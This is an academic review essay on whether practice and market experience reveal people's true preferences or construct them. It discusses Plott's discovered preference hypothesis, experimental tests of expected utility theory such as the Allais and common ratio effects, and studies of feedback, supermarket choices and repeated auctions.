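Convergence is easily confused with the weaker claim that people's choices become more consistent over time. Suppose Ben, who took soup from the full menu but salad when soup was the only alternative, eats at the canteen for a month and ends up taking soup whenever he can. His choices would look the same whether he had discovered that he likes soup best or had started with no settled view and formed a habit.

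Ben might even settle on the wrong dish. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, model people who learn what they like by trying it. Trying something new means giving up something else, so people do not try everything. Their choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at their true preferences. If Ben wrongly expects to love the pasta, he will order it and find out, but if he wrongly expects to hate it, he may never order it and so never discover his mistake. Over time, people in the model therefore become too pessimistic about things they have not tried. Ben's choices could satisfy the weak axiom for the rest of his life without revealing that he would have liked pasta best.

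The relevance claim looks reasonable for groceries, which people buy every week, but much less so for houses, careers and pensions. Delaney and colleagues find that learning is less likely when goods are rare or expensive, or when people have to buy them in large quantities. It is also less likely for people who are poor, impatient or averse to risk. So even if practice works as Plott supposed, people may get the least practice at their most important choices.

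### Smith, Harrison and Binmore

Sugden names Vernon Smith (1989), Glenn Harrison (1994) and Ken Binmore (1999) as economists who, like Plott, defended expected utility theory by appealing to the effects of experience, though their emphases differed.

Harrison emphasised incentives. In many experiments, a person who chooses the option she likes less gives up very little. In Kahneman and Tversky's version of Allais's best-known problems, for example, the riskier option pays an average of 2,409 Israeli pounds against 2,400 in the first problem, and 825 against 816 in the second. Someone who cared only about her average winnings would lose 9 pounds by choosing wrongly, so she would have little reason to think hard. But low stakes alone do not explain why most people choose the safer option in the first problem and the riskier one in the second. Harrison's defenders can answer that when two options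 are nearly equal, even a slight attraction to certainty can decide the choice. People would then lose little money through the violations, but the attraction would still exist, and Harrison's defenders would need evidence that it disappears when more money is at stake.

Binmore expected economic theory to predict well in a laboratory only if the problem is fairly simple and seems simple to the people facing it, the incentives are adequate, and there is enough time for trial and error. This position is more modest than Plott's, because it concerns where the theory works and does not require that people already have a preference to discover. But if economists may dismiss a failed experiment because one of these conditions was missing, they should not rely on the theory in everyday situations where the same condition is missing.

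Smith was more interested in markets than in individuals. Irwin and Yuengert (2016), in *The Laboratory as a Discovery Process?*, discuss his later argument that experiments establish the "ecological rationality" of markets, which means roughly that the rules and norms that emerge in a market suit their setting even though nobody designed them. In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Smith also stressed that people respond to values beyond those one would expect from a narrow idea of rationality. On this view, a market can produce sensible results even if its traders have not each worked out a consistent ranking. Someone could therefore accept all of Smith's evidence about markets and still doubt that Dora has an underlying utility for £40.

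### Discovery, construction and two kinds of learning

On the plain revealed preference approach, Dora's first choice is as good a guide to her preferences as her hundredth. Plott thinks the hundredth is a better guide, and that an economist should discount the first if the two conflict. An economist can't tell from the choices alone how to weight them, so the discovered preference hypothesis needs a theory about which conditions help people to express what they want.

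Many psychologists think instead that people often construct a preference while they are answering a question, using whatever cues are available. Dora may start from the £40 prize and adjust downwards when someone asks her for a price, but look mainly at the chance of winning when someone asks her to choose. She may have had no earlier preference that would make either answer right or wrong. Both views allow that inexperienced people can be inconsistent and that practice can make them more consistent, but they differ over whether the preference existed before the practice.

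What the practice teaches also matters. *Preference Discovery* uses a distinction from the economists Jacinto Braga and Chris Starmer between institutional learning and value learning. Institutional learning is learning how a task or market works and which action serves one's ends in it. Value learning is learning how much one likes the options. Someone at her first auction may know exactly what a painting is worth to her but not how to bid for it. Someone offered a fruit she has never tasted may understand the price but not know whether she wants the fruit.

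Repeating a task does not necessarily provide both kinds of learning. A person who bids for a fruit in ten auctions but never eats the fruit gets practice at bidding but learns nothing about its taste. Loomes and colleagues therefore distinguish repeated markets from repeated consumption, and most of the market experiments they discuss are about repeated markets.

With money lotteries, institutional learning is easy to picture. Dora can learn that overstating her selling price costs her money, or that a 25% chance comes up about one time in four. Value learning is more puzzling, because she already knows what £40 is. If people discover their attitude to risk, as Plott suggests, she could learn, for example, how she feels when she turns down a certain £40 and then wins nothing. But if she plays the same gamble a hundred times, her wins and losses largely even out. She may then become more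 willing to gamble because the risk to her total winnings is relatively small, and not because she has learned how she feels about a single gamble.

### What expected utility theory contributes

Plott's hypothesis would be vague without an account of what coherent preferences look like. For risky choices, the axioms of expected utility theory provide one.

The theory also gives an economist a reason to check whether Dora's answers move closer together as she gains experience. If she has an underlying utility for £40, he can treat her answers of 0.6 and 0.48 as two inaccurate measurements of it. Without the theory, he would have two unrelated facts about how she answers questions.

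It also suggests why people might change. Many people find the axioms attractive as principles, so someone who noticed that she had broken one might want to revise her choices. Sugden recounts that Kahneman and Tversky themselves wrote in *Prospect Theory* that people normally correct such anomalies when they realise that their preferences are inconsistent, and that the anomalies persist where people have no opportunity to find out. Sugden objects that they gave no evidence for this, and thinks they may have included it as a tactical concession to economists. He uses the term "latent rationality" for the underlying assumption that coherent preferences exist within a person whose choices are incoherent.

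Together, these points make an argument for the discovered preference hypothesis. People want their choices to be coherent, and the axioms describe what coherence requires. Through practice and feedback, people learn where their choices are incoherent and correct them, so their eventual choices express what they wanted all along.

Each step is open to challenge. Allais thought that a rational person could deliberately violate the independence axiom, and such a person would see nothing to correct. Others might accept the axioms but not bother to correct their violations. *Rationality as a Process* points out that finding and resolving inconsistencies takes mental effort, and that making preferences fully consistent is probably not worth that effort.

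Feedback is a problem too, because violations of independence are easy to miss. Suppose Dora gambles on a 12.5% chance of £100, which conflicts with her earlier choice of a certain £40. She will win nothing seven times out of eight, but whether she wins or loses does not show whether she was right to gamble. Nor can she learn from any single result that this choice conflicts with her earlier one. She would have to compare the two problems herself, or someone would have to point out the connection. Choosing between lotteries and then watching the dice is therefore quite different from practising archery, where the archer can see a miss and knows which way to adjust.

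Even if Dora notices the conflict and wants to remove it, the axioms do not determine how she should do so. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make this point about the Allais problems in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. By the theory's standards, choosing the safer option in both problems is no more rational than choosing the riskier option in both. Likewise, Dora could become consistent by raising her second answer to 0.6, by lowering her first to 0.48, or by settling on 0.55. Each revision would satisfy the axioms, whether or not she had an underlying utility for £40 all along. If she had one, at most one of these revisions is a discovery, and the others are consistent but mistaken. If she had none, she has simply made a decision.

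Expected utility theory therefore contributes most to the coherence claim, which it makes precise, and it also makes convergence measurable. It does not support the existence claim, because the representation theorem assumes that a person's preferences already satisfy the axioms. It also gives no reason to think that practised choices are the ones that matter to economists.

### Kahneman's objection

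Plott proposed that the rational choice model should explain general tendencies in behaviour and that psychology should explain the deviations. In a comment published alongside Plott's 1996 chapter and quoted by Sugden, Kahneman called this division of labour "deeply problematic". He described it as a strategy in which economists never give up the assumption of rationality, because whenever people behave irrationally, economists assume that the rationality is latent.

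He compared it to the study of vision. People judge distances well but make systematic errors, such as overestimating distances in fog. A psychologist who followed Plott's strategy would treat accurate judgements as normal and try to explain only the errors. But accurate judgements also need explaining, and the errors help to explain them. The mistake in fog is evidence that people use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. Similarly, whatever leads Dora to price the $ bet too high may also influence her choices when they look perfectly rational.

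Plott could reply that he was not trying to do psychology. An economist who wants to predict the price of wheat needs to know what practised traders do, but doesn't need to know how their minds work. This reply is consistent with his opening contrast between the two disciplines, and with his argument in 1986 that economists keep the theory because nothing else accomplishes as much. It is a fair defence of the rational model as a tool for predicting markets. But it doesn't defend the discovered preference hypothesis, which also makes a claim about what is in people's minds before they have practised.

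A better reply is to explain how people come to choose accurately. Loomes and colleagues, who are sceptical of the hypothesis, think the most credible mechanism is that people in a repeated market correct the errors that have cost them something. Suppose a mug is worth £5 to Dora, and she bids £8 in an auction where winners pay a price set by someone else's bid. If the price is £7, she gets the mug and loses £2, so she should bid less next time. If the price is £9, she doesn't get the mug and her overbid costs her nothing, so she has no reason to change it. The mechanism explains both accuracy and error, as Kahneman asked, and it implies that some errors will persist however much people practise.

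It does assume, however, that Dora can tell the mug is worth only £5 to her once she has bought it. Kahneman's comparison with vision is, if anything, too generous to Plott on this point. A psychologist can check someone's judgement of distance with a tape measure. Infante and colleagues allow that some economic choices can also be checked. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks an expensive tariff has made a mistake, since a cheaper one would have given her the same thing. But there is no independent ranking of coffee mugs or gambles to compare someone's choice with, so economists cannot use this method to show that practice has brought her closer to the truth.

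### How much experience is enough?

According to Plott's hypothesis, people reveal their preferences once they have enough experience and strong enough incentives. If they still violate expected utility theory after ten rounds, a defender can say that they needed twenty rounds or larger prizes. In *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001) raise the concern that the hypothesis appears to insulate the theory from any experimental evidence against it.

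They respond that if the hypothesis is true, certain features of an experiment should confuse people and hide their preferences, so an experimenter can try to remove those features in advance. They recommend giving each participant just one distinct choice task for real, so that she does not have to work out how one task bears on another. If violations persist in such a simple setting, a defender can no longer blame the complexity of the experiment, though he might still say that the participant needed more practice.

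Another answer is to state in advance what counts as enough experience. In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel (2024) do this by adapting the consistency tests that economists use for ordinary choices. They record the order in which a person makes her choices and label each option as tried or untried. In their models, she discovers her definite preference between two options only once she has chosen each at least once. Here are four lunches chosen by a customer who can order only soup or salad each day.

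| Day | Tried before | Chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Neither | Soup |
| Tuesday | Soup | Salad |
| Wednesday | Soup and salad | Soup |
| Thursday | Soup and salad | Salad |

By Tuesday she has already failed the standard test, because she has chosen soup over salad and then salad over soup. Ferreira and Gravel's approach allows this reversal, since she had not yet tried the salad when she chose on Tuesday. From Wednesday she has tried both, so the hypothesis in this form predicts that her choices will fit one ranking, and Thursday's choice contradicts that prediction. A defender could reply that one taste is too few, but would then have to say how many it takes, and an experimenter could test that version. The approach also shares the usual limits of revealed preference. If she had chosen soup on Thursday, she might have discovered a taste for soup, but her choice would have been equally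 consistent with forming a habit.

Tufano derives a prediction that can be tested without deciding how much experience is enough. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns people to several separate markets for an unfamiliar good that they cannot resell, and nobody can infer its value to themselves from its value to others. Underlying valuations should then be the same, on average, in every market. People may make errors at first, and these may lean in one direction, as when inexperienced sellers ask for too much. But the errors should lean the same way in every market, so the average first-round bid should be the same across markets. Practice may then raise or lower the average bid, but it should do so by the same amount in every market. If the averages start out equal and then diverge, with each market following its own early prices, a defender of the hypothesis cannot easily blame a lack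 of practice, because the gap grew as people gained experience.

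## Whether practice and incentives remove the violations

Since Kahneman and Tversky's survey, experimenters have paid people for their choices, simplified the tasks and let participants repeat them. In several of these experiments, violations of expected utility theory became less common but did not disappear. It is harder to tell whether the participants who became more consistent had discovered their preferences.

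### One choice for real money

Most experimenters give each participant a long list of choices and pay out on only one, drawn at random at the end. This costs less than paying for every choice, and it stops people from gambling more freely once they have won some money. But it also turns the experiment into a lottery. If Dora makes 20 choices, each has a 1 in 20 chance of counting, so her choices together form one large lottery. If her preferences satisfy independence, she can answer each question as if it were the only one, but otherwise her answer to one question may depend on the other 19. This method is therefore only sure to work for people who satisfy the axiom that the experimenter wants to test.

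Dora might also get tired, copy her earlier answers, or follow a run of safe choices with a risky one. Giving her only one real choice avoids these problems.

In a single-task design, an experimenter might offer one randomly selected group a choice between £40 for certain and a 50% chance of £100, and another group a choice between a 25% chance of £40 and a 12.5% chance of £100. If everyone has an expected utility ranking, about the same share of each group should choose the £40 option. Cubitt and colleagues reviewed tests that used a single real task and found the same violations of independence as in other experiments. They concluded that the discovered preference hypothesis does not justify scepticism about these effects.

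However, someone who makes a single choice has had no practice. Extra rounds would provide it, but they could let one answer affect another. An experimenter could have each person repeat one problem many times, but people who never see the second problem cannot notice that their choices in the two would conflict. Because each person faces only one problem, the design can show that the two groups chose differently, but not that any particular person violated the theory.

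### How robust the Allais patterns are

The common consequence effect, which comes from Allais's best-known pair of problems, depends heavily on how experimenters set up the choice. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) examined 81 experiments from 29 studies in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and called the effect "fragile". The effect is likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the largest, and when the experimenter lists the final probabilities instead of describing the lottery in stages. Kahneman and Tversky's version had all three features. Some ways of dividing the probability between outcomes tend to reverse the effect.

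This may support Harrison's emphasis on incentives, since people may think harder about real money. The size of the prize could also matter, and experimenters can rarely afford to pay very large prizes, such as 100 million francs per student.

The common ratio effect, in which people switch to the riskier option when all the chances of winning shrink by the same factor, also varies with the experiment's design. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reanalysed 143 designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 observations. The effect appeared more often when the experimenter shrank the chances a lot and when the middle prize was close to the largest. By the usual measure, about 78% of these designs show it.

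The usual measure may exaggerate the violations, though, because people's choices are noisy. Suppose Dora has an expected utility ranking after all, with u(£40) = 0.6 and u(£100) = 1. A certain £40 beats a 50% chance of £100 by 0.6 to 0.5. When the experimenter divides the chances by four, the £40 option still wins, but only by 0.15 to 0.125. If her judgement is equally noisy in both problems, she will make more mistakes in the second because the gap is smaller. Say she takes the safer option 80% of the time in the first problem and 57.5% of the time in the second. If the two choices are independent, the chance that she makes Allais's combination, safer then riskier, is 0.8 × 0.425 = 34%, while the chance of the opposite combination is 0.2 × 0.575 = 11.5%. Her violations are about three times as likely to go in Allais's direction, although her underlying preferences don't violate the theory.

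McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking people for amounts of money. Dora would be asked what certain sum is as good as a 60% chance of £100, and then what sum, received with a 25% chance, is as good as a 15% chance of £100. According to expected utility theory, both answers should be £40. If her errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they should not make one answer tend to be higher than the other. In an online experiment with 900 participants, the researchers found no systematic common ratio preference. They also gave the same people ordinary choices, and showed how noise could produce the common ratio effect even in people without the preference.

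If they are right, violations may fall with practice simply because people answer the same question more consistently. That is a kind of convergence, but these people may have had expected utility rankings from the start, or may have learned only to repeat their answers.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that errors in valuations need not cancel out. Suppose Dora overestimates a lottery's utility as often as she underestimates it, and by as much. Because each extra pound adds less to her utility than the last, her overestimates are further off in pounds. Shrinking the chances magnifies these errors, so her average answers to the two questions will differ even if she satisfies expected utility theory. For a cautious person like Dora, this bias would exaggerate the common ratio effect, so it does not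 explain why the valuation experiment found none. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid also prove that, under reasonable assumptions about noise, a wide range of valuations is consistent with expected utility theory.

They prefer to check whether the majority choice switches between the two problems, because noise like Dora's should not cause a switch. Of the 143 designs, 41% show a switch in the direction of the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In the ordinary choices from the 2024 experiment, both figures are 10%.

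A determined defender of expected utility theory can explain even a majority switch by supposing that different people make the errors in each problem. In Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problems, 80% chose the safer option in the first problem and 35% in the second. Suppose 60% of people really prefer the safer options and 40% the riskier ones. If the larger group follow their preference in the first problem and the smaller group choose at random, 60% + 20% = 80% choose the safer option. If the larger group choose at random in the second problem and the smaller group take the safer option one time in eight, 30% + 5% = 35% choose it.

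This fits the numbers, but a standard this lenient would accept almost any choices as consistent with expected utility theory. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on people who weight probabilities as prospect theory describes, and therefore violate expected utility theory. The lenient standard rejected expected utility theory in 3 of the experiments, and the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

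The amounts on offer may explain why the 2024 experiment found so few majority switches. Earlier experimenters mostly used options with similar average payouts, where a slight attraction to certainty can tip the choice. Echenique and Tserenjigmid checked 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities for one person with prospect theory preferences and found the common ratio effect in only 383 (10.5%). Someone can therefore violate independence and still look like an expected utility maximiser in most of the problems she faces.

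Response times provide another way to separate noise from preference, because people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better to them. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices 11 times, with real money at stake and no feedback. If a student chooses the safer option more often overall, and at least as often as the riskier one within any time limit, such as two or three seconds, then a broad class of models of noisy choice can fit her data only if she prefers the safer option. The researchers could identify a preference this way about 89% of the time.

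In one of the three common ratio problems, 9% of the students with identifiable preferences preferred the gamble to the certain sum, but 61% preferred the riskier option when the chances of winning were reduced. Results were similar in the other two and in two of the three common consequence problems. This is good evidence that many people's violations are more than noise. It is weaker evidence about the effect of practice, because the analysis pools all 11 repetitions and so can't show whether violations became less common in the later ones.

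McGranaghan's group has since found some evidence of the preference too. A Caltech seminar abstract reports small but significant common ratio preferences, along with common consequence preferences that run opposite to Allais's. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues report that no leading alternative to expected utility theory can explain the patterns they found across many prizes and probabilities.

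### Practice with and without feedback

In 2001 the economist John Hey published an experiment in which 53 people faced the same 100 choices between pairs of lotteries in five sessions, held at least two days apart. According to *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025), the experiment gave no evidence that people learned to behave more rationally.

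In *Learning in the Allais Paradox*, van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) tested whether feedback reduces violations of expected utility theory. They gave 52 students two trial rounds and then fifteen real ones, with a new pair of common ratio problems in each round. Half the students saw their chosen lottery played out after every decision, while the other half could learn only by thinking. Van de Kuilen and Wakker concluded that choices converged to the theory with feedback, but less so without it.

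They have also published the raw choices. Each column below covers 26 students over five rounds, which makes 130 pairs of choices.

| Choices in the two problems | Feedback, rounds 1–5 | Feedback, rounds 11–15 | No feedback, rounds 1–5 | No feedback, rounds 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer in both | 25 | 30 | 21 | 18 |
| Riskier in both | 44 | 63 | 27 | 25 |
| Allais's pattern | 37 | 26 | 53 | 56 |
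| The opposite pattern | 24 | 11 | 29 | 31 |

The last two rows are violations. With feedback, violations fell from 61 to 37, while without it they rose slightly, from 82 to 87. The feedback group had fewer violations even in the first five rounds, perhaps by luck or because feedback worked quickly.

But the specific tendency that Allais described did not clearly fade. With feedback, Allais's pattern outnumbered its opposite by 13 in the early rounds and by 15 in the late ones. This gap should have narrowed if practice had mainly removed an attraction to certainty. Practice seems instead to have made the students' choices less erratic in general. With only 26 students in each group, though, a few people could have determined the result.

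A later experiment with 62 participants measured how people weight probabilities. Participants' weights moved significantly closer to the actual probabilities, which expected utility theory uses as weights, when they saw the result of each choice straight away, but not when they made repeated choices without seeing the results. Plott's hypothesis predicts this pattern, and it is more direct evidence than a count of violations.

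It is unclear whether the feedback taught the participants about the odds (institutional learning) or how it feels to lose (value learning), or whether the wins and losses drew their attention to the long run.

Other experimenters have found improvement without feedback. Dohmen and Gerasimou describe an experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt, published in 2015, in which 54 students made the same 20 choices four times. Violations of independence became less common, as did inconsistencies in attitudes to risk and cases where splitting one outcome into two with the same prize changed the choice.

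Dohmen and Gerasimou's own experiment was much larger, with 308 participants in Britain and Germany. Each participant saw fifteen menus of two, three or four lotteries, five times each and without feedback. Prizes went up to £24 or €24, and each participant was paid the result of one randomly drawn choice. Participants could also put off a decision, but if that menu was drawn for payment, they lost £0.50 or €0.50 and had to choose then. The first and last rounds presented the menus in the same order to make them easy to compare.

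| Share of participants | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fit expected utility theory | 24% | 40% |
| Choices fit some strict ranking | 34% | 57.5% |
| Violate transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Violate the weak axiom | 60% | 31.5% |
| Violate independence | 32% | 25% |

Across all 75 choices, 17% of participants fitted expected utility theory. This figure is generous in one respect, because Dohmen and Gerasimou allowed that a participant who chose different lotteries from the same menu in different rounds might be indifferent between them. They required strict preferences within each round.

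Almost all of the rise from 24% to 40% came from people learning to follow a ranking, whether or not that ranking satisfied expected utility theory. Of the participants whose choices fitted a strict ranking, 70% also satisfied the theory in the first round and 69% did in the last. Violations of independence fell only a little, and the fall was of borderline statistical significance. If people were discovering underlying preferences in this experiment, practice helped them find a ranking but did not make that ranking more likely to obey the theory.

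The experiment also provides some evidence that people endorsed their later choices. When participants had chosen different lotteries from the same two-lottery menu in the first and last rounds, the experimenters showed them the menu again and asked which lottery they now preferred, without telling them which they had chosen first. Participants named their later choice in 71% of cases and their earlier choice in 25.5%. In the rest, they did not know. We would expect this result if their first choices were mistakes, but also if they had formed habits, since the last round was fresher in their memory.

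### From the laboratory to the supermarket

If practice helps people discover their preferences, it should show in their everyday shopping. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared the laboratory choices of 1,055 people with two years of their purchases from a supermarket chain in southern China. In the laboratory, each person made 22 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one. The exchange rates between tokens and cash varied between decisions. For the supermarket, the researchers examined the amounts of meat and vegetables each person bought every month and the prices they paid.

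They scored both sets of choices on the same scale. A score of 1 means that some ranking fits all of a person's choices. A score of 0.95 means that a ranking fits if we count her as rejecting a basket only when it was more than 5% cheaper than the one she bought. The average scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But each person's two scores were uncorrelated, so people who chose consistently in the experiment were no more likely than anyone else to do so in the supermarket.

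Consistency was more strongly correlated between tasks in the same laboratory. Chen and colleagues gave another 302 shoppers three tasks: choosing between risky accounts, dividing money with a stranger, and splitting a budget between ham and tomatoes. Correlations between their consistency scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Within the supermarket, correlations between different foods or years were at most 0.19.

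These low correlations limit what we can conclude from the comparison, because a score that barely predicts the same person's score for other foods is unlikely to predict her behaviour in a laboratory. Tastes also change over the year. Shoppers' preferences between meat and vegetables, for example, were different in spring than in autumn and winter, and wanting more vegetables in spring is not irrational. Finally, the scores measure only whether people follow a ranking, not whether they satisfy independence in the supermarket.

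Still, the results cast doubt on the claim that everyday experience brings out a general capacity for coherent choice. Although people have bought food for years, the researchers could rule out random behaviour for only 23% of them in the supermarket, compared with 77% in the experiment. Practice seems to help within a setting. People who shopped more often had higher scores in the supermarket, and average scores in the experiment rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second. But learning to choose consistently in one setting may not help someone do so in another.

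### Discovery, a simple rule or average winnings

Someone who becomes more consistent may have discovered her preferences, or she may have started to maximise her average winnings. A person who cares only about average winnings satisfies expected utility theory, because her utility is the amount of money. So if practice pushes everyone towards the option with the higher average, their violations will disappear, whatever they wanted at the start.

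Van de Kuilen and Wakker's data fit this explanation quite well. With feedback, the number of consistent pairs rose by 24, and pairs in which the student chose the riskier option both times accounted for 19 of that increase. Four of the 26 students took the riskier option in every problem in the first five rounds, and nine did so in the last five. In common ratio experiments, the riskier option usually pays at least as much on average. Dohmen and Gerasimou also mention an experiment by Art and Haruvy in which the 60 participants tended to become less risk-averse over several rounds with feedback.

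People who gamble repeatedly have a sensible reason to think about averages. In seven studies with 2,391 participants, DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016), in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, found that common ratio effects were smaller, on average, when people chose for many plays of a gamble. But the effects did not vanish, so thinking about averages probably explains only part of the improvement.

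A concern for average payouts does not explain Dohmen and Gerasimou's results. In their test of independence, both lotteries in each pair had the same average payout, so this concern gave no reason to prefer one over the other. Also, of the 53 people whose choices fitted expected utility theory throughout, 52 were risk-averse.

A simple rule could explain those results, however. A participant might always take the lottery with the smallest chance of winning nothing, and break ties by choosing the one with the better second-highest prize. Her choices in this experiment would then pass every test of expected utility theory without her ever having to weigh a prize against a probability. She could also apply the rule faster each time. Average decision times did fall, from 20.7 seconds in the first round to 8.1 in the last, but people who had discovered their preferences would speed up too.

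Chen and colleagues found signs of rules like this in their laboratory tasks. When the two exchange rates were similar, about a quarter of participants kept choosing options near the middle of the list. Of those who did this with the risky accounts, 45% also did it when dividing money with a stranger, compared with 20% of everyone else. The researchers thought this overlap more likely came from people responding in the same way to two similar screens than from a connection between attitudes to risk and to generosity.

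One way to test whether people are following a rule is to give them new problems in which the rule would lead to a strange choice. The participant who minimises her chance of winning nothing would have to take a 51% chance of £10 over a 50% chance of £1,000. If she did, we could hardly say that practice had revealed how much she values money. If she chose the chance of £1,000, and her choices in a wide range of unfamiliar problems still fitted the utilities measured at the end of her practice, it would seem more likely that she had discovered her preferences.

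An experimenter could test whether people drift towards choosing by average winnings by offering options with equal averages and paying for a single play. If people are discovering their own attitudes to risk, cautious people should become more reliably cautious and bold people more reliably bold. If they are drifting towards averages, cautious people should become less cautious, and choices between options with equal averages should not become more consistent.

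Asking people to identify their own mistakes is not yet a reliable shortcut. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of identifying risky choices that people could improve. One looks for specific misconceptions, one uses people's stated confidence, and one checks whether the same behaviour appears in a related task where it is clearly a mistake. The methods identified different choices and had conflicting implications about which attitudes to risk are legitimate.

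A more decisive experiment would randomly assign people to different sets of practice problems, some that reward caution and others that reward boldness, and then give everyone the same new problem for real money. If practice reveals preferences that people already had, the groups should choose alike on average after enough practice. If each group instead carries over the habits that its problems encouraged, practice has made people consistent by changing how they choose.

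Luck could serve the same purpose in experiments with feedback. When participants know the odds, they learn nothing new about the next gamble from a run of wins. If early winners become consistently bold and early losers become consistently cautious, both groups could satisfy expected utility theory by the end. The preferences each person "discovered" would then depend on luck, even if, as a defender of the hypothesis might say, she had learned how winning or losing feels.

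## Whether markets correct preferences or shape them

Repeated auctions with the same traders provide some of the most encouraging evidence for the discovered preference hypothesis. Bids and asks in these auctions have often moved towards what standard theory predicts. The traders may have been discovering what the goods were worth to them, or they may have been following the prices they saw.

### Buying and selling prices

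Suppose Dora owns a coffee mug and would sell it for no less than £6. Economists call this price her willingness to accept. Her willingness to pay is the most she would pay for the mug if she did not own it. According to standard theory, the two should be almost equal for something as cheap as a mug. But since Jack Knetsch and John Sinden reported a disparity in 1984, researchers have repeatedly found that people's selling prices exceed their buying prices by far more than the theory can explain. If Dora would pay only £3, an economist has two answers, £3 and £6, for what the mug is worth to her.

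Loomes and colleagues describe two main explanations for why people ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. One is that people bargain out of habit, asking for too much when they sell and offering too little when they buy. The other is loss aversion, which means that people give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size.

If the gap between bids and asks comes from misplaced bargaining, practice should shrink it, and the gap did shrink in several experiments with repeated auctions. A defender of the discovered preference hypothesis can say that each trader had a single value all along, and that her bids rose toward it while her asks fell toward it.

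The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from John List's *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003). He studied traders in two real marketplaces, including one for sports cards, and found that the more experienced they were, the closer their behaviour came to what standard theory predicts. Selection could explain this, since people who are reluctant to part with their cards are unlikely to become dealers. List therefore ran an experiment to separate the two explanations, and concluded that experience itself played a significant role.

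This is good evidence that experience changes how people trade, but it is less clear what the traders learned. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, distinguish uncertainty about which good a person prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, and conjecture that the second matters more for people's reluctance to trade. If so, experienced dealers may have known from the start how much they liked each card, and only learned to be comfortable trading them. That would be institutional learning, which is part of Plott's account, but it would not show that anyone had discovered a preference.

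Experience also does not seem to make dealers consistent in every way. Loomes and his co-authors cite a 2002 study in which List found that professional sports-card dealers valued a larger bundle less than a smaller one contained within it, a "more is less" effect.

### Discipline and shaping

A median-price selling auction is one way a market might correct someone's valuation. Five traders each own the same lottery. The experimenter goes through a list of prices and asks each trader whether she would sell at each one. The highest price she refuses is her ask, and the middle ask becomes the market price. Anyone who asked for less than the market price sells her lottery at that price, and the others keep theirs. If the asks are £3, £4, £6, £8 and £9, the price is £6 and the first two traders receive £6 each. The auction then starts again.

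A trader who knows what the lottery is worth to her should ask for exactly that. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) gives the reasoning for the random offers of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, which also applies here: asking for more can only lose her a sale she wants, and asking for less can only make her sell too cheaply. She also can't raise the price she receives by asking for more, because the trader who sets the price never sells.

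Now suppose that Dora values the lottery at £5 but asks for £8. According to the market discipline hypothesis, she will correct her ask if it has cost her something, given her underlying valuation. According to the shaping hypothesis, her valuation will move towards the prices she observes, even though they carry no relevant information. The two hypotheses make different predictions about her next ask.

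| Market price | What happens to Dora | Market discipline predicts | Shaping predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | She keeps the lottery, as she should | No change | A lower ask |
| £6 | She keeps the lottery and misses a gain of £1 | A lower ask | A lower ask |
| £9 | She sells and gains £4 | No change | A higher ask |

A seller who values a lottery at £5 but asks for more than £6 will keep it when the market price is £6, instead of getting £6 for it. This gives her a reason to ask for less next time, but asking for less also brings her closer to the price she has just seen. An economist who sees her ask fall therefore can't tell whether she is correcting a mistake or being drawn toward the price.

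The two accounts differ when the price is £9. Dora sells for £9 whether she asks for £8 or £5, so she has no reason to correct her ask. But if prices shape her valuation, her next ask will rise further from £5. For example, if each ask moves a quarter of the way towards the last price, she will next ask for £8.25.

In many real markets, it makes sense to learn from the price. Someone selling a painting, for example, may learn what she could get for it elsewhere. But Dora knows the odds and prizes of her lottery and can't sell it outside the laboratory. The price reflects how other traders feel about the risk, which should not matter to her.

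Shaping could explain much of the early evidence that the buying–selling gap shrinks. Many of the experiments used second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder buys at the second-highest bid, or the lowest asker sells at the second-lowest ask. Buyers therefore see prices near the top of the bids, and sellers see prices near the bottom of the asks. If people move their bids and asks towards the prices they see, bids rise, asks fall and the gap shrinks, even if no one has discovered their preferences.

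Loomes and colleagues describe an experiment that Knetsch, Tang and Thaler published in 2001. Groups of ten traded coffee mugs repeatedly under different pricing rules. Under the second-price rule, bids rose and asks fell, which narrowed the gap between them. Under a ninth-price rule, where buyers saw a low price and sellers saw a high one, bids fell and asks rose, so the gap widened. These opposite results are hard to explain if the traders were all discovering what a mug was worth to them.

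### Which inconsistencies fade

A median-price auction avoids this tilt because buyers and sellers both see a price from the middle of the range. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) used these auctions to compare the shaping hypothesis with the idea that traders learn to act on underlying preferences. The gap still shrank, so the tilt in second-price auctions can't be the only reason it shrinks. They also found evidence of shaping, although Tufano later described the evidence up to that point as rather weak.

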